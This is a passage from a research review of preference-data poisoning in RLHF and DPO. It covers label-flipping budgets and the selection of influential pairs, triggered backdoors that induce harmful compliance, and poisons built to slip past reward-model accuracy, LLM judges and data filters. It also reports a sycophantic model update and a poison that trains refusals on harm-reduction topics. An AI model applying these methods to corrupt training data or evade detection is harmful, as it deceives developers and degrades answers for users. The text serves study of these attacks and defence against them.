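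An attacker can do better by choosing a trait that few clean labels cover. For example, ordinary feedback rarely concerns a setting such as `verify=False`, so little in the clean data counteracts the insecure code planted through user votes. This flaw needs no trigger, so it lowers quality constantly, but only on one kind of task. The edited rubrics lowered quality more broadly but changed many more labels.

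Another triggerless method changes no labels or text at all, only which pairs go into the training set. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests this method, which Aden-Ali and colleagues developed earlier the same year. The attacker writes an instruction $s$, such as one telling a model to be extremely sycophantic, and gives each existing pair the score

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x, s)}{p(y_l \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p(y_l \mid x)}.$$

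Here $p$ is the probability that a small model gives to an answer. The score is high when the instruction makes the model favour the chosen answer more than before. The attacker adjusts the scores for length and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs. The selected pairs seem unrelated to sycophancy.

The researchers kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, shortened the answers to 20 tokens, and trained five models with DPO. All five became more likely to change their answers to factual questions to match a belief the user had stated, compared with both the starting models and models trained on a random selection. Four were unrelated to the small model that scored the pairs. Someone who publishes a "filtered" version of a public dataset could use this method, and checking every label against the original would reveal no changes. But the attacker has to control which 3% of the pairs the developer trains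 on, which an annotator or ordinary user can't do.

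## How many labels an attacker must change

RankPoison lengthened answers by flipping as few as 3% of the labels, while an attack meant to make answers harmful on every prompt had to flip a quarter of them. The share needed depends on what the clean labels reward, whether the attack uses a trigger, and which pairs the attacker picks, because some flips change the trained model far more than others.

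### Why some flips do more than others

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works out the effect of a flip exactly for DPO with a log-linear policy. Such a model describes each answer by a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and learns one weight for each feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y')\big)}.$$

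Write $d(\theta) = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)$ for the gap between DPO's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. As in RankPoison's quality filter, a flip changes the pair's loss by exactly $d$. The sum in the denominator above is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the gap:

$$d(\theta) = \beta\,\theta^\top\big[\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The constant comes from the starting model. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which is its slope with respect to each weight, and the flip shifts this gradient by

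$$\Delta g = \nabla_\theta\, d(\theta) = \beta\big[\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big].$$

The weights $\theta$ have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The strength of each label's push still varies with the gap, as it does for a reward model, but the strengths for the correct and flipped labels always add up to 1 (for example, 0.12 and 0.88 at a gap of 2). A flip removes the correct label's push and adds the flipped label's push in the opposite direction, so the total shift stays the same.

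The effects of several flips therefore add up. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training on the poisoned data ends at those weights if the gradient shifts from all the flips sum to $-g^\dagger$. Finding the smallest such set of flips is computationally hard in general, but its size has a simple lower bound. The paper scales the features so that one flip can shift the gradient by at most $2\beta$, which means the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. A target close to the result of clean training usually has a small $g^\dagger$, so a modest change should usually take fewer flips than a drastic one.

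As an illustration that does not come from the paper, suppose one of the features is the answer's length in tokens. Flipping a pair in which the rejected answer is longer shifts the length part of the gradient in proportion to the length gap, so flipping one pair with a 100-token gap shifts it as much as flipping ten pairs with 10-token gaps. If length were the only feature, either attack would produce the same model.

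RankPoison's last step ranks pairs by this same gap, and its results fit the pattern, although it used RLHF and a neural network. Without the quality filter, its flips added 53 tokens to the average answer, compared with 10 for the same number of random flips.

Each flip also affects features other than length. If the attacker always picks pairs with a longer rejected answer, the shifts in length all point the same way, while the shifts in unrelated features may partly cancel. How far flips can add up depends on how closely they align. Let $B$ be the size of the largest single shift and $\mu$ the highest similarity between the directions of any two, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. The paper proves that no set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

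$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big[K + \mu K(K-1)\big].$$

With $\mu = 0$, 100 flips can shift the gradient by at most $10B$. With $\mu = 1$, the limit is $100B$.

The researchers tested their search methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using fixed features from the small language model DistilBERT. In one test, they picked 7 of 50 pairs, calculated the total shift from flipping their labels, and then tried to recover the pairs from that total. Two methods found all seven, one of them in about 0.14 milliseconds. Because the target came from a known set of flips, the test shows that the search can work, but not how many flips a useful target such as longer answers would take.

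In a real network, the features themselves change during training. A flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount,

$$\beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

but this vector now depends on the current parameters, and the attacker has to run the full model on every pair to calculate it. Flips that cancel the gradient at the target make it a place where training could stop. The loss of a neural network can have many such places, and training may end at a different one. In RLHF, the fixed shift holds for a reward model with fixed features, but reinforcement learning follows and the theorem doesn't cover its outcome. For current chat models, the ten-to-one comparison is therefore a guide to which pairs an attacker would flip, not a forecast of how much longer the answers would get. (Defenders can use the theorem too: *Robust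 Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* builds a defence on it.)

### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

If only the total shift matters, different sets of flips can produce the same model, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues developed a method that starts from an existing attack, such as RankPoison, and searches for a smaller set of label changes that would train the same reward model. To use it, the attacker needs to see the whole labeled dataset.

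Let $\Phi$ be a table with one column per pair, holding the differences between the two answers' features. Let $a$ be the original attack's label changes and $\zeta$ the cheaper ones. The method solves

$$\min_{\zeta} \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi a,$$

while keeping every label between its two possible values. The constraint sets one condition per feature, and there is one unknown per pair. With 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features, many different sets of changes meet the conditions. With more features than pairs, the original attack is usually the only solution. The cheapest solution can include fractions of a flip, which the attacker has to round.

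Kusaka and colleagues also prove limits on the cost. Some of the original label changes may cancel one another out and have no effect on the reward model. If $u$ is what remains after removing that part, any attack with the same effect costs at least

$$\frac{\sum_i u_i^2}{\max_i |u_i|}.$$

For example, if $u$ is 0.5 on each of 1,000 pairs, the minimum is 500 flips. They also prove an upper limit, but it is generally no lower than the original number of flips when each pair has a single either-or label. In simulations, fewer flips than the original number were enough once there were about five pairs per feature.

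They then applied the method to RankPoison's 5% attack under DPO. The table gives the average increase in answer length before and after the reduction.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Poisoning ratio after reduction | Length increase, original | Length increase, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 4.3% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 4.5% | 29% | 29% |
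| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 4.6% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 3.5% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 3.5% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 4.0% | 163% | 127% |

As the theory predicts, the method saved more flips when there were more pairs per feature. On a third dataset, with fewer pairs than features, it saved none.

It was less able to preserve the attack's effect. With Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, removing 30% of the flips halved the added length. Running plain RankPoison at 3.5% might have done as well, but the main results don't include that comparison. With Llama-2-13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, fewer flips made the answers longer, which the theory doesn't explain. DPO trained the whole network in these tests, so the features did not stay fixed.

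Kusaka and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an attacker could change far fewer labels if the network can reshape its features, because the conditions could then reduce to a single one. They consider this too pessimistic for practice, since training would have to settle on one particular solution among many.

### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An attacker who injects pairs can design them for the purpose, but has to outweigh the clean labels without changing any. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many pairs are enough. They assumed fixed features and an attacker who can write a pair with any desired difference between its answers. For RLHF on single answers, the number (before rounding up) is at most

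$$\frac{1}{0.278}\Big(\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|\Big),$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ is the list of reward weights that produces the attacker's target, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The result grows linearly with the clean dataset because every clean pair may push against the target, while each injected pair can offset only a limited amount. Their limit for DPO grows in the same way.

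These formulas give a number that is certainly sufficient but can be far higher than necessary. If $\omega^\dagger$ has size 1, the formula gives about seven injected pairs per clean pair. Baumgärtner and colleagues changed how often models mentioned a brand by adding about one pair per hundred.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of pairs an attacker must inject, but the formula subtracts $\bar n$, so for a large enough dataset the bound is negative and doesn't constrain the attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites their work as showing that the number of pairs needed grows linearly with the dataset. Their actual result is weaker and leaves open whether a fixed number could be enough.

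### With and without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. They used 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so 0.5% of the labels is about 212 flips. They trained a clean DPO model and ranked the pairs by how much higher the model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. They then flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs and added a trigger to the prompts in those pairs. The table shows GPT-4's ratings of Llama-2-7B's answers to triggered prompts after five passes over the data. The ratings range from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request.

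| Poisoning ratio | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Flipping a selected 0.5% of the pairs worked as well as flipping 4% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast this 0.5% with the roughly 4% that Rando and Tramèr needed in earlier work on RLHF with PPO. However, random flips also needed about 4% to 5% under DPO, so the difference comes mainly from how the pairs were chosen. The benefit of selection does seem specific to DPO, since Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection with PPO and gained nothing. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages, with a separate reward model, protects PPO.

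The 0.5% figure also depends on the model and the length of training. After two training passes, Llama's rating at 0.5% was only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random flips. With Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, flipping a selected 0.5% had about half the effect of flipping 4% at random, as scored by a clean reward model, and selected flips matched the random ones at about 1%. The attacker also needs access to the right model, because the most influential 0.5% of pairs for Llama hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% with each other.

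A lower $\beta$ made the models easier to poison, presumably because it lets them move further from the starting model. The earlier minimum of $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips does not necessarily rise as $\beta$ falls. Each flip shifts the gradient less, but the pull of the clean labels, which is part of $g^\dagger$, also weakens.

Results for attacks without a trigger matter more for length inflation and general quality loss. These attacks required changing 25% of the labels even when the pairs were specially selected, and 50% when they were chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues, who tested this on Mistral 7B, call even 25% impractical in a real setting.

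A simple calculation suggests why making answers longer took so many fewer flipped labels. Suppose all pairs count equally and the clean labels favour one kind of answer in a share $p$ of them. To cancel that preference, the attacker must flip the labels on $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the dataset. That is 40% if harmless answers win 90% of pairs, but only 8% if shorter answers win 58%, which is roughly how often the clean reward model preferred them in RankPoison's main experiment. RankPoison cancelled that preference by flipping 5%, probably because it chose pairs with large differences in length.

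Clean labels usually favour the better answer much more consistently than they favour a particular length. An attacker should therefore have to change more labels to lower quality on every prompt than to lengthen answers, unless the attack targets a trait that few labels cover.

Pathmanathan and colleagues flip the labels on the pairs about which the clean model is most certain, to reverse what a model learns from them. RankPoison's quality filter instead discards such pairs to keep the model safe.

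### Poisoning two stages of training

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, and an attacker may be able to poison those too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested poisoning at both stages on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models. Their trigger was the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." They replaced some refusals in the fine-tuning data with harmful answers, and in the preference data they flipped labels at random on prompts with the trigger.

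Poisoning 2% of the refusals made the fine-tuned model comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests, but preference training on clean data with DPO or PPO reduced that rate to nearly zero. The poison still made a later attack easier. The DPO results below are for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Refusals poisoned | Preference labels flipped | Harmful compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
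| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe 0.5% plus 1% as the same total budget as 1.5% in one stage, but the percentages are of datasets of different sizes. For the 4,500 refusals, 0.5% is about 23 examples. For the preference data, it would be more than 200 pairs if the study used all the harmlessness data that Pathmanathan and colleagues counted. Combining the stages therefore needed fewer poisoned examples than the percentages suggest.

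With PPO, flipping 5% of the reward model's training labels had almost no effect by itself, but it restored the harmful behaviour in the larger models when the fine-tuning data also contained poison. Flips alone had a weaker effect here than in the PPO result reported earlier for 4% to 5% of labels, perhaps because the models differed.

All of these attacks used a trigger and aimed at harmful compliance. An attacker could similarly add a few padded answers to the fine-tuning data and then flip labels to favour longer answers, but Sanderson and colleagues did not test this.

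### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Fu and colleagues come closest to describing how an attack's effect changes with the share of poisoned data. In an experiment separate from their quality attack, they tried to make models mention a chosen name and varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5%. The name's frequency had a log-linear relationship with that share, meaning the results lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that even very little poisoned data can have a substantial effect.

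Fu and colleagues measured this relationship for inserted names, not for a loss of helpfulness or truthfulness, and it may not hold for length or quality. A particular name is rare in ordinary answers, so a few extra mentions are easy to notice. Length varies from one answer to the next, so a small average increase is hard to detect. RankPoison had no visible effect at 1%.

A higher ratio doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs in DPO produced the attacker's intended response in only 30% of tests with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The models had learned to favour the poisoned answers in the training pairs, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote. This may be because DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, which doesn't necessarily make the model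 likely to write it. The researchers also trained for only one pass over the data, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the effect of poison tends to grow over several passes.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

A percentage is the wrong measure if the same number of poisoned examples works in a dataset of any size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this for triggers that make a model write gibberish. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. They report the same pattern for fine-tuning.

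The finding may not carry over to a general change in style. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so adding clean text adds no evidence against the link between the trigger and the gibberish. But every clean preference pair whose answers differ in length is evidence about whether longer answers are preferred, and a larger dataset contains more of these pairs. In the earlier calculation for WebGPT, flipping 980 of 19,600 pairs raised the length term from 0.23 to 0.43. With 330,000 pairs and the same starting bias, 980 flips would raise it only to 0.24.

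The length experiments are consistent with this, though they were not designed to test it. At the same 5% ratio, RankPoison's main run flipped about 16,500 labels, while Kusaka and colleagues flipped about 3,700 in a smaller version of the same dataset. Answers grew by broadly similar percentages in both. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the share of flipped labels matters more than the number. A better test would keep the number of flips fixed and add clean pairs until the answers stopped getting longer.

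## What makes the poison covert, and how it is measured

A developer could notice poisoning in the labels, the reward model or the finished language model. Flipped labels may look like honest disagreement between annotators, the reward model may be almost as accurate as before, and the finished model may pass its usual tests. An attack that is hidden in one of these places can be obvious in another, so each needs its own measurement.

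### Labels that look like honest disagreement

The clean reward model that Wang and colleagues trained for RankPoison agreed with the safety label on 69.92% of test pairs. It therefore disputed about 30% of labels that nobody had tampered with. At that rate, about 99,000 of the dataset's 330,000 labels would look wrong to it, six times as many as RankPoison flips. (The true number is probably lower, since a model tends to agree more with the labels it was trained on.)

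RankPoison's flips should also look less suspicious than most of these disputed labels, because its quality filter picks pairs whose two answers get similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an honest annotator would choose the flipped label 43% of the time if the scores differ by 0.3, but less than 2% of the time if they differ by 4. Averaging this probability over all the flipped pairs would measure how well they blend in, but Wang and colleagues did not publish that average.

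Injected pairs have to be disguised differently. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write each poisoned reply to resemble the original preferred one, and discarded any that were more than 1.5 times as long as the original. An attack meant to make answers longer is harder to hide this way, because it depends on the added length.

### Reward models that stay accurate

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested their reward models on ordinary preference pairs, then on pairs made up of a poisoned reply and the reply people had originally preferred. The figures are averages over the brands and other entities that the poisoned replies promoted or disparaged.

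| | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | Reddit data, clean | Reddit data, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Poisoned reply scores higher | 22.2% | 87.8% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

The poison transformed the reward models' preferences without changing their accuracy, presumably because ordinary test pairs rarely mention Coca-Cola or Pfizer.

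RankPoison lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.97 percentage points, even though a length bias should be harder to hide because the answers in almost every test pair differ in length. Over the same period of training, the share of pairs in which the longer answer scored higher rose by 8.65 points. If both figures come from the same test pairs, the poisoned model reversed its ranking on at least 8.65% of them. At that minimum, the rankings of 4.8% of all pairs changed from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

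A one-point fall in accuracy is also easy to miss, because an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of roughly one point on a test set of 2,300 pairs, about the size of HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

### Finished models that pass their tests

Wang and colleagues checked general quality with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). On GPT-4's answers to the AlpacaEval questions, the poisoned model scored 5.80 and the clean one 5.81. This suggests that the poison did not broadly damage the model's language ability. But the test uses GPT-4's text, so a model could pad its own answers and still score well. For attacks with a trigger, the stealthiness score described earlier compares the model's answers to prompts without the trigger with those of a clean baseline.

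### Three ways to measure added length

Wang and colleagues measured length inflation in three ways: the mean length of the answers, the share of prompts on which the poisoned model's answer was longer than the clean model's, and how often the reward model gave the longer answer in a test pair the higher score. The first two can make the same attack look quite different.

| Model and attack | Growth in mean length | Prompts with a longer answer |
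|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, RankPoison | 12% | 50.20% |
| LLaMA-13B, random flips | 12% | 64.92% |
| LLaMA-7B, RankPoison | 36% | 73.10% |
| LLaMA-7B, RankPoison without the quality filter | 84% | 82.41% |

The mean doesn't show how many answers became longer. In the first two rows, the mean rose by the same proportion, but many more of the LLaMA-13B answers became longer. A few very long answers, or a poison that acts only on some prompts, can raise the mean while most answers stay the same length.

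The share of longer answers has the opposite weakness, because one extra token counts as much as 500. Removing the quality filter more than doubled the added length but raised this share by only nine points. Ties also lower the share, because an answer of the same length counts as "not longer". With random flips on hh-rlhf, the mean length hardly changed, yet the poisoned model's answer was longer on only 42.74% of prompts. Some of the other answers were probably the same length. A result below 50% therefore doesn't prove that an attack failed, although Wang and colleagues drew that conclusion about the 1% poisoning ratio.

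A developer can measure the reward model's preference for longer answers before any reinforcement learning, but this preference only roughly predicts how long the language model's answers will be. Wang and colleagues trained the poisoned reward model for one, two or three passes over the data. The reward model trained for one pass favoured the longer answer most often, yet the language model trained against it wrote the shortest answers. With DPO, there is no separate reward model to measure.

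None of these measures can tell padding from useful content. When someone asked how to make a bomb at home, the clean model refused in 46 tokens and the poisoned model in 127, most of them repeating that bombs are illegal and dangerous. The token count would be the same if the extra 81 tokens had contained something new. The non-length reward gain discussed earlier compares answers of similar length, but it relies on a reward model's scores, and here the attacker has altered the reward model.

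### Without a clean baseline

Researchers can compare a poisoned model with a clean baseline, but an outside observer sees only the released model. A developer who downloaded an already poisoned dataset may also have no clean copy to train a baseline on.

An outsider could compare a model with its previous version instead, but versions differ for many reasons. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor. Anthropic says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. An outsider who measured the output of both versions would find the increase, but couldn't tell from the lengths alone whether a deliberate choice, a bias in the data or an attacker caused it.

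Poisoning is easier to detect when the developer suspects a particular trigger, because they can test the same model with and without it. If the poison has no trigger, the developer would have to train another model on trusted labels for comparison, which takes a full training run and requires knowing which labels to trust.

### LLM judges that reward detail

Developers often use an LLM judge to compare two models' answers, and a judge that favours long answers can score padding as an improvement. In Wang and colleagues' helpfulness test, GPT-4 scored the clean and poisoned models' answers from 1 to 10. The poisoned model scored higher on 17.78% of questions, the clean model scored higher on 11.61%, and they tied on 70.61%. Excluding ties, the poisoned model scored higher about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack preserved helpfulness.

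However, their prompt asked GPT-4 to rate "the helpfulness and level of detail" of the answers, with priority to helpfulness. A longer answer is likely to look more detailed even if it repeats itself. The result is therefore good evidence that this test would not have exposed the attack, but weak evidence that users would have found the answers just as helpful. Repeating the comparison without mentioning detail, or having people read the answers, would help show whether the answers were as helpful to users.

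Newer judges vary in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs in which one answer had been expanded with filler. Three judges, including a Llama model, preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer had been truncated, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

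*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less verbosity bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. But it used a single grading rubric and one fixed measure of length difference, and it warns against assuming that the bias has gone away on other tasks. The expanded pairs are closer to what a length poison produces, so they are probably the better guide here.

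Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects judges' choices through the amount of information in an answer. If that fully explained the bias, repeating a point wouldn't make judges favor an answer. The three judges that preferred filler suggest that information isn't the whole explanation, at least for some models.

### Win rates at equal length

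One remedy is to estimate which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for a benchmark of 805 instructions. The original benchmark's score is the average probability that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline model's. The baseline here is the fixed model that every tested model is compared with, not a model trained on clean labels.

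Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. For a tested model $m$, a baseline model $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the models' general quality. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to extremely long adds little. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Once the regression is fitted, setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

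Suppose that a padded model is slightly worse than the baseline, with a quality difference of −0.2, and that $\phi$ is 0.8. On an instruction of neutral difficulty, its answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.61, and the total of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.2 and the chance falls to 45%, so the correction moves the padded model from first place to second.

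To see how easily someone could manipulate the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model and measure | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

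The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from extra detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence that this rise was more than chance was moderate (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also prefer longer answers, so close agreement with them doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

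*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) later found that the corrected score can still be moved. Changing the length that a Llama-3-8B model was told to aim for shifted its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper proposes putting a length limit in each instruction to make the expected answer length clearer.

The method also falls short for detecting a length poison, because it removes the reward for padding but doesn't penalise it. If a poisoned model gives the same content as a clean one in twice as many words, an ideal correction would give both the same score, so a developer has to track length separately.

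The other gap follows from the formula, though nobody seems to have tested it on a poisoned model. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing questions on which the model's answer is much longer than the baseline's with questions on which it isn't. If a poison made every answer longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's general quality. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on $\phi$ to stop people from raising their score by cutting bad answers short. With uniform padding, that penalty would make the regression count the judge's preference for length as quality, and the padded model would look better than it is.

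### Poisoned data that raises a benchmark score

Most attackers only try to keep test scores from falling. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) examines poisoned data that also raises a benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. The main experiments fine-tuned models on example answers, not preference pairs. They covered three tasks, two small models and five ways for the data to reach training, including some in which the attacker supplies the benchmark. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the implanted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger.

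In one test, the attacker lowered the quality of answers on particular topics. The benchmark, FalseReject, measures how often a model answers harmless questions on sensitive subjects instead of refusing. The attacker supplied data that trained models to answer such questions but to refuse those about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drug use. The poisoned examples made up 2% of the training set, or 266 of 13,300.

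| Model | FalseReject score, before → after | Refusals on the targeted topics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 → 90.3 | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 → 86.6 | 99.7% |

The benchmark contained no questions on the two targeted topics, so the refusals could not lower the score. A clean version of the same data might have raised the score further, since gains in this setting shrank as the share of poison grew. But a developer with only the poisoned version would see a large improvement and no sign that it could have been larger.

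Standard filters did not find the poisoned examples either. One flagged inputs that were unusually hard for a language model to predict. When set to flag at most 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in a general-knowledge test and none in the other two tests. The poisoned inputs were easier to predict than the clean ones, so a filter that flagged unusually predictable text might have done better.

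The evidence for preference data is weaker. In the DPO test, where the attack had the low success rates reported earlier, the helpfulness score rose from 58.2 to 76.5 for the Qwen model and from 39.4 to 40.4 for the Pythia model. Each experiment was run only once, and none measured whether real developers would adopt the data.

A length poison might attract developers in the same way. If they chose between datasets using raw win rates from a judge that favours long answers, the dataset that produced wordier models could look better. AlpacaEval results make this plausible. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their having exploited the judge's bias.

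### How soon companies noticed a drop in quality

No public case shows how long a real preference poison would go unnoticed, but accidental drops in quality give some idea. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed the offline tests mentioned earlier and a trial with a small group of users, who, according to OpenAI, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began the release on a Thursday, recognised the problem by Sunday and started to withdraw the update on Monday.

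OpenAI had therefore used user approval in both training, through users' votes, and testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Length poisoning could escape notice in a similar way if a developer trained a model on labels that favour long answers and then tested it with a judge that also favours them.

Anthropic took much longer to find faults in the systems that run its models in the summer of 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that users began to report worse answers in early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs.

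An unofficial summary, also called *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), dates the first bug to 5 August, when it affected only 0.8% of requests. A change on 29 August made it much worse. At the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), says its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation" that users reported. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the relevant conversations.

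Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of the three causes was an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal tests, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. The table compares how long each problem lasted. For the 2025 bugs, the end date is when Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had dealt with all the causes.

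| Problem | Began | Correction | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Three bugs lower Claude's quality | 5 August 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 38 |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code loses earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code limits answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

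OpenAI's problem was conspicuous and reached everyone at about the same time. Anthropic's 2025 bugs were intermittent and at first affected few requests, which is closer to how a triggered poison would look from outside. The length limit lasted only four days, but Anthropic found the fault while it was already investigating complaints about the other two changes. A mild drop in quality on its own might have lasted longer. These cases are a biased sample, because problems that nobody notices are never publicly reported.

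In each case, the company could return to an earlier version or setting. Anthropic found the harmful length limit by removing lines from the instructions one at a time and testing the same model again, which gave it a clean baseline with little extra work. To test a suspicious batch of preference labels the same way, a developer would have to remove the batch and retrain the model.

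## Countermeasures and what they miss

A developer who suspects poisoning can discard doubtful preference pairs, correct the reward for length, or change the training loss so that bad labels have less effect. Researchers built most of these methods to deal with natural length bias or careless annotators. They seem to have tested only one, a simple data filter, against a deliberate length attack.

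### Filtering the data

A flipped label contradicts the labels on similar pairs, so its training loss should be high. Wang and colleagues therefore took the data that RankPoison had altered, removed the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss, and trained again.

| | Mean length in tokens | Longer than the clean baseline's answer | Harmful answers | Reward model's accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
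| Clean baseline | 63.10 | – | 7.41% | 69.92% |
| RankPoison | 85.63 | 73.10% | 9.90% | 68.95% |
| RankPoison after filtering | 76.83 | 65.31% | 11.96% | 69.93% |

The filter removed 39% of the added length, but the share of harmful answers rose further. The reward model's accuracy returned to its level without poisoning, so a developer who relied on that figure would have thought the problem was solved. The filter may have caused the extra harm by removing useful safety pairs, but the comparison doesn't include a run with the filter on clean data, which would test this.

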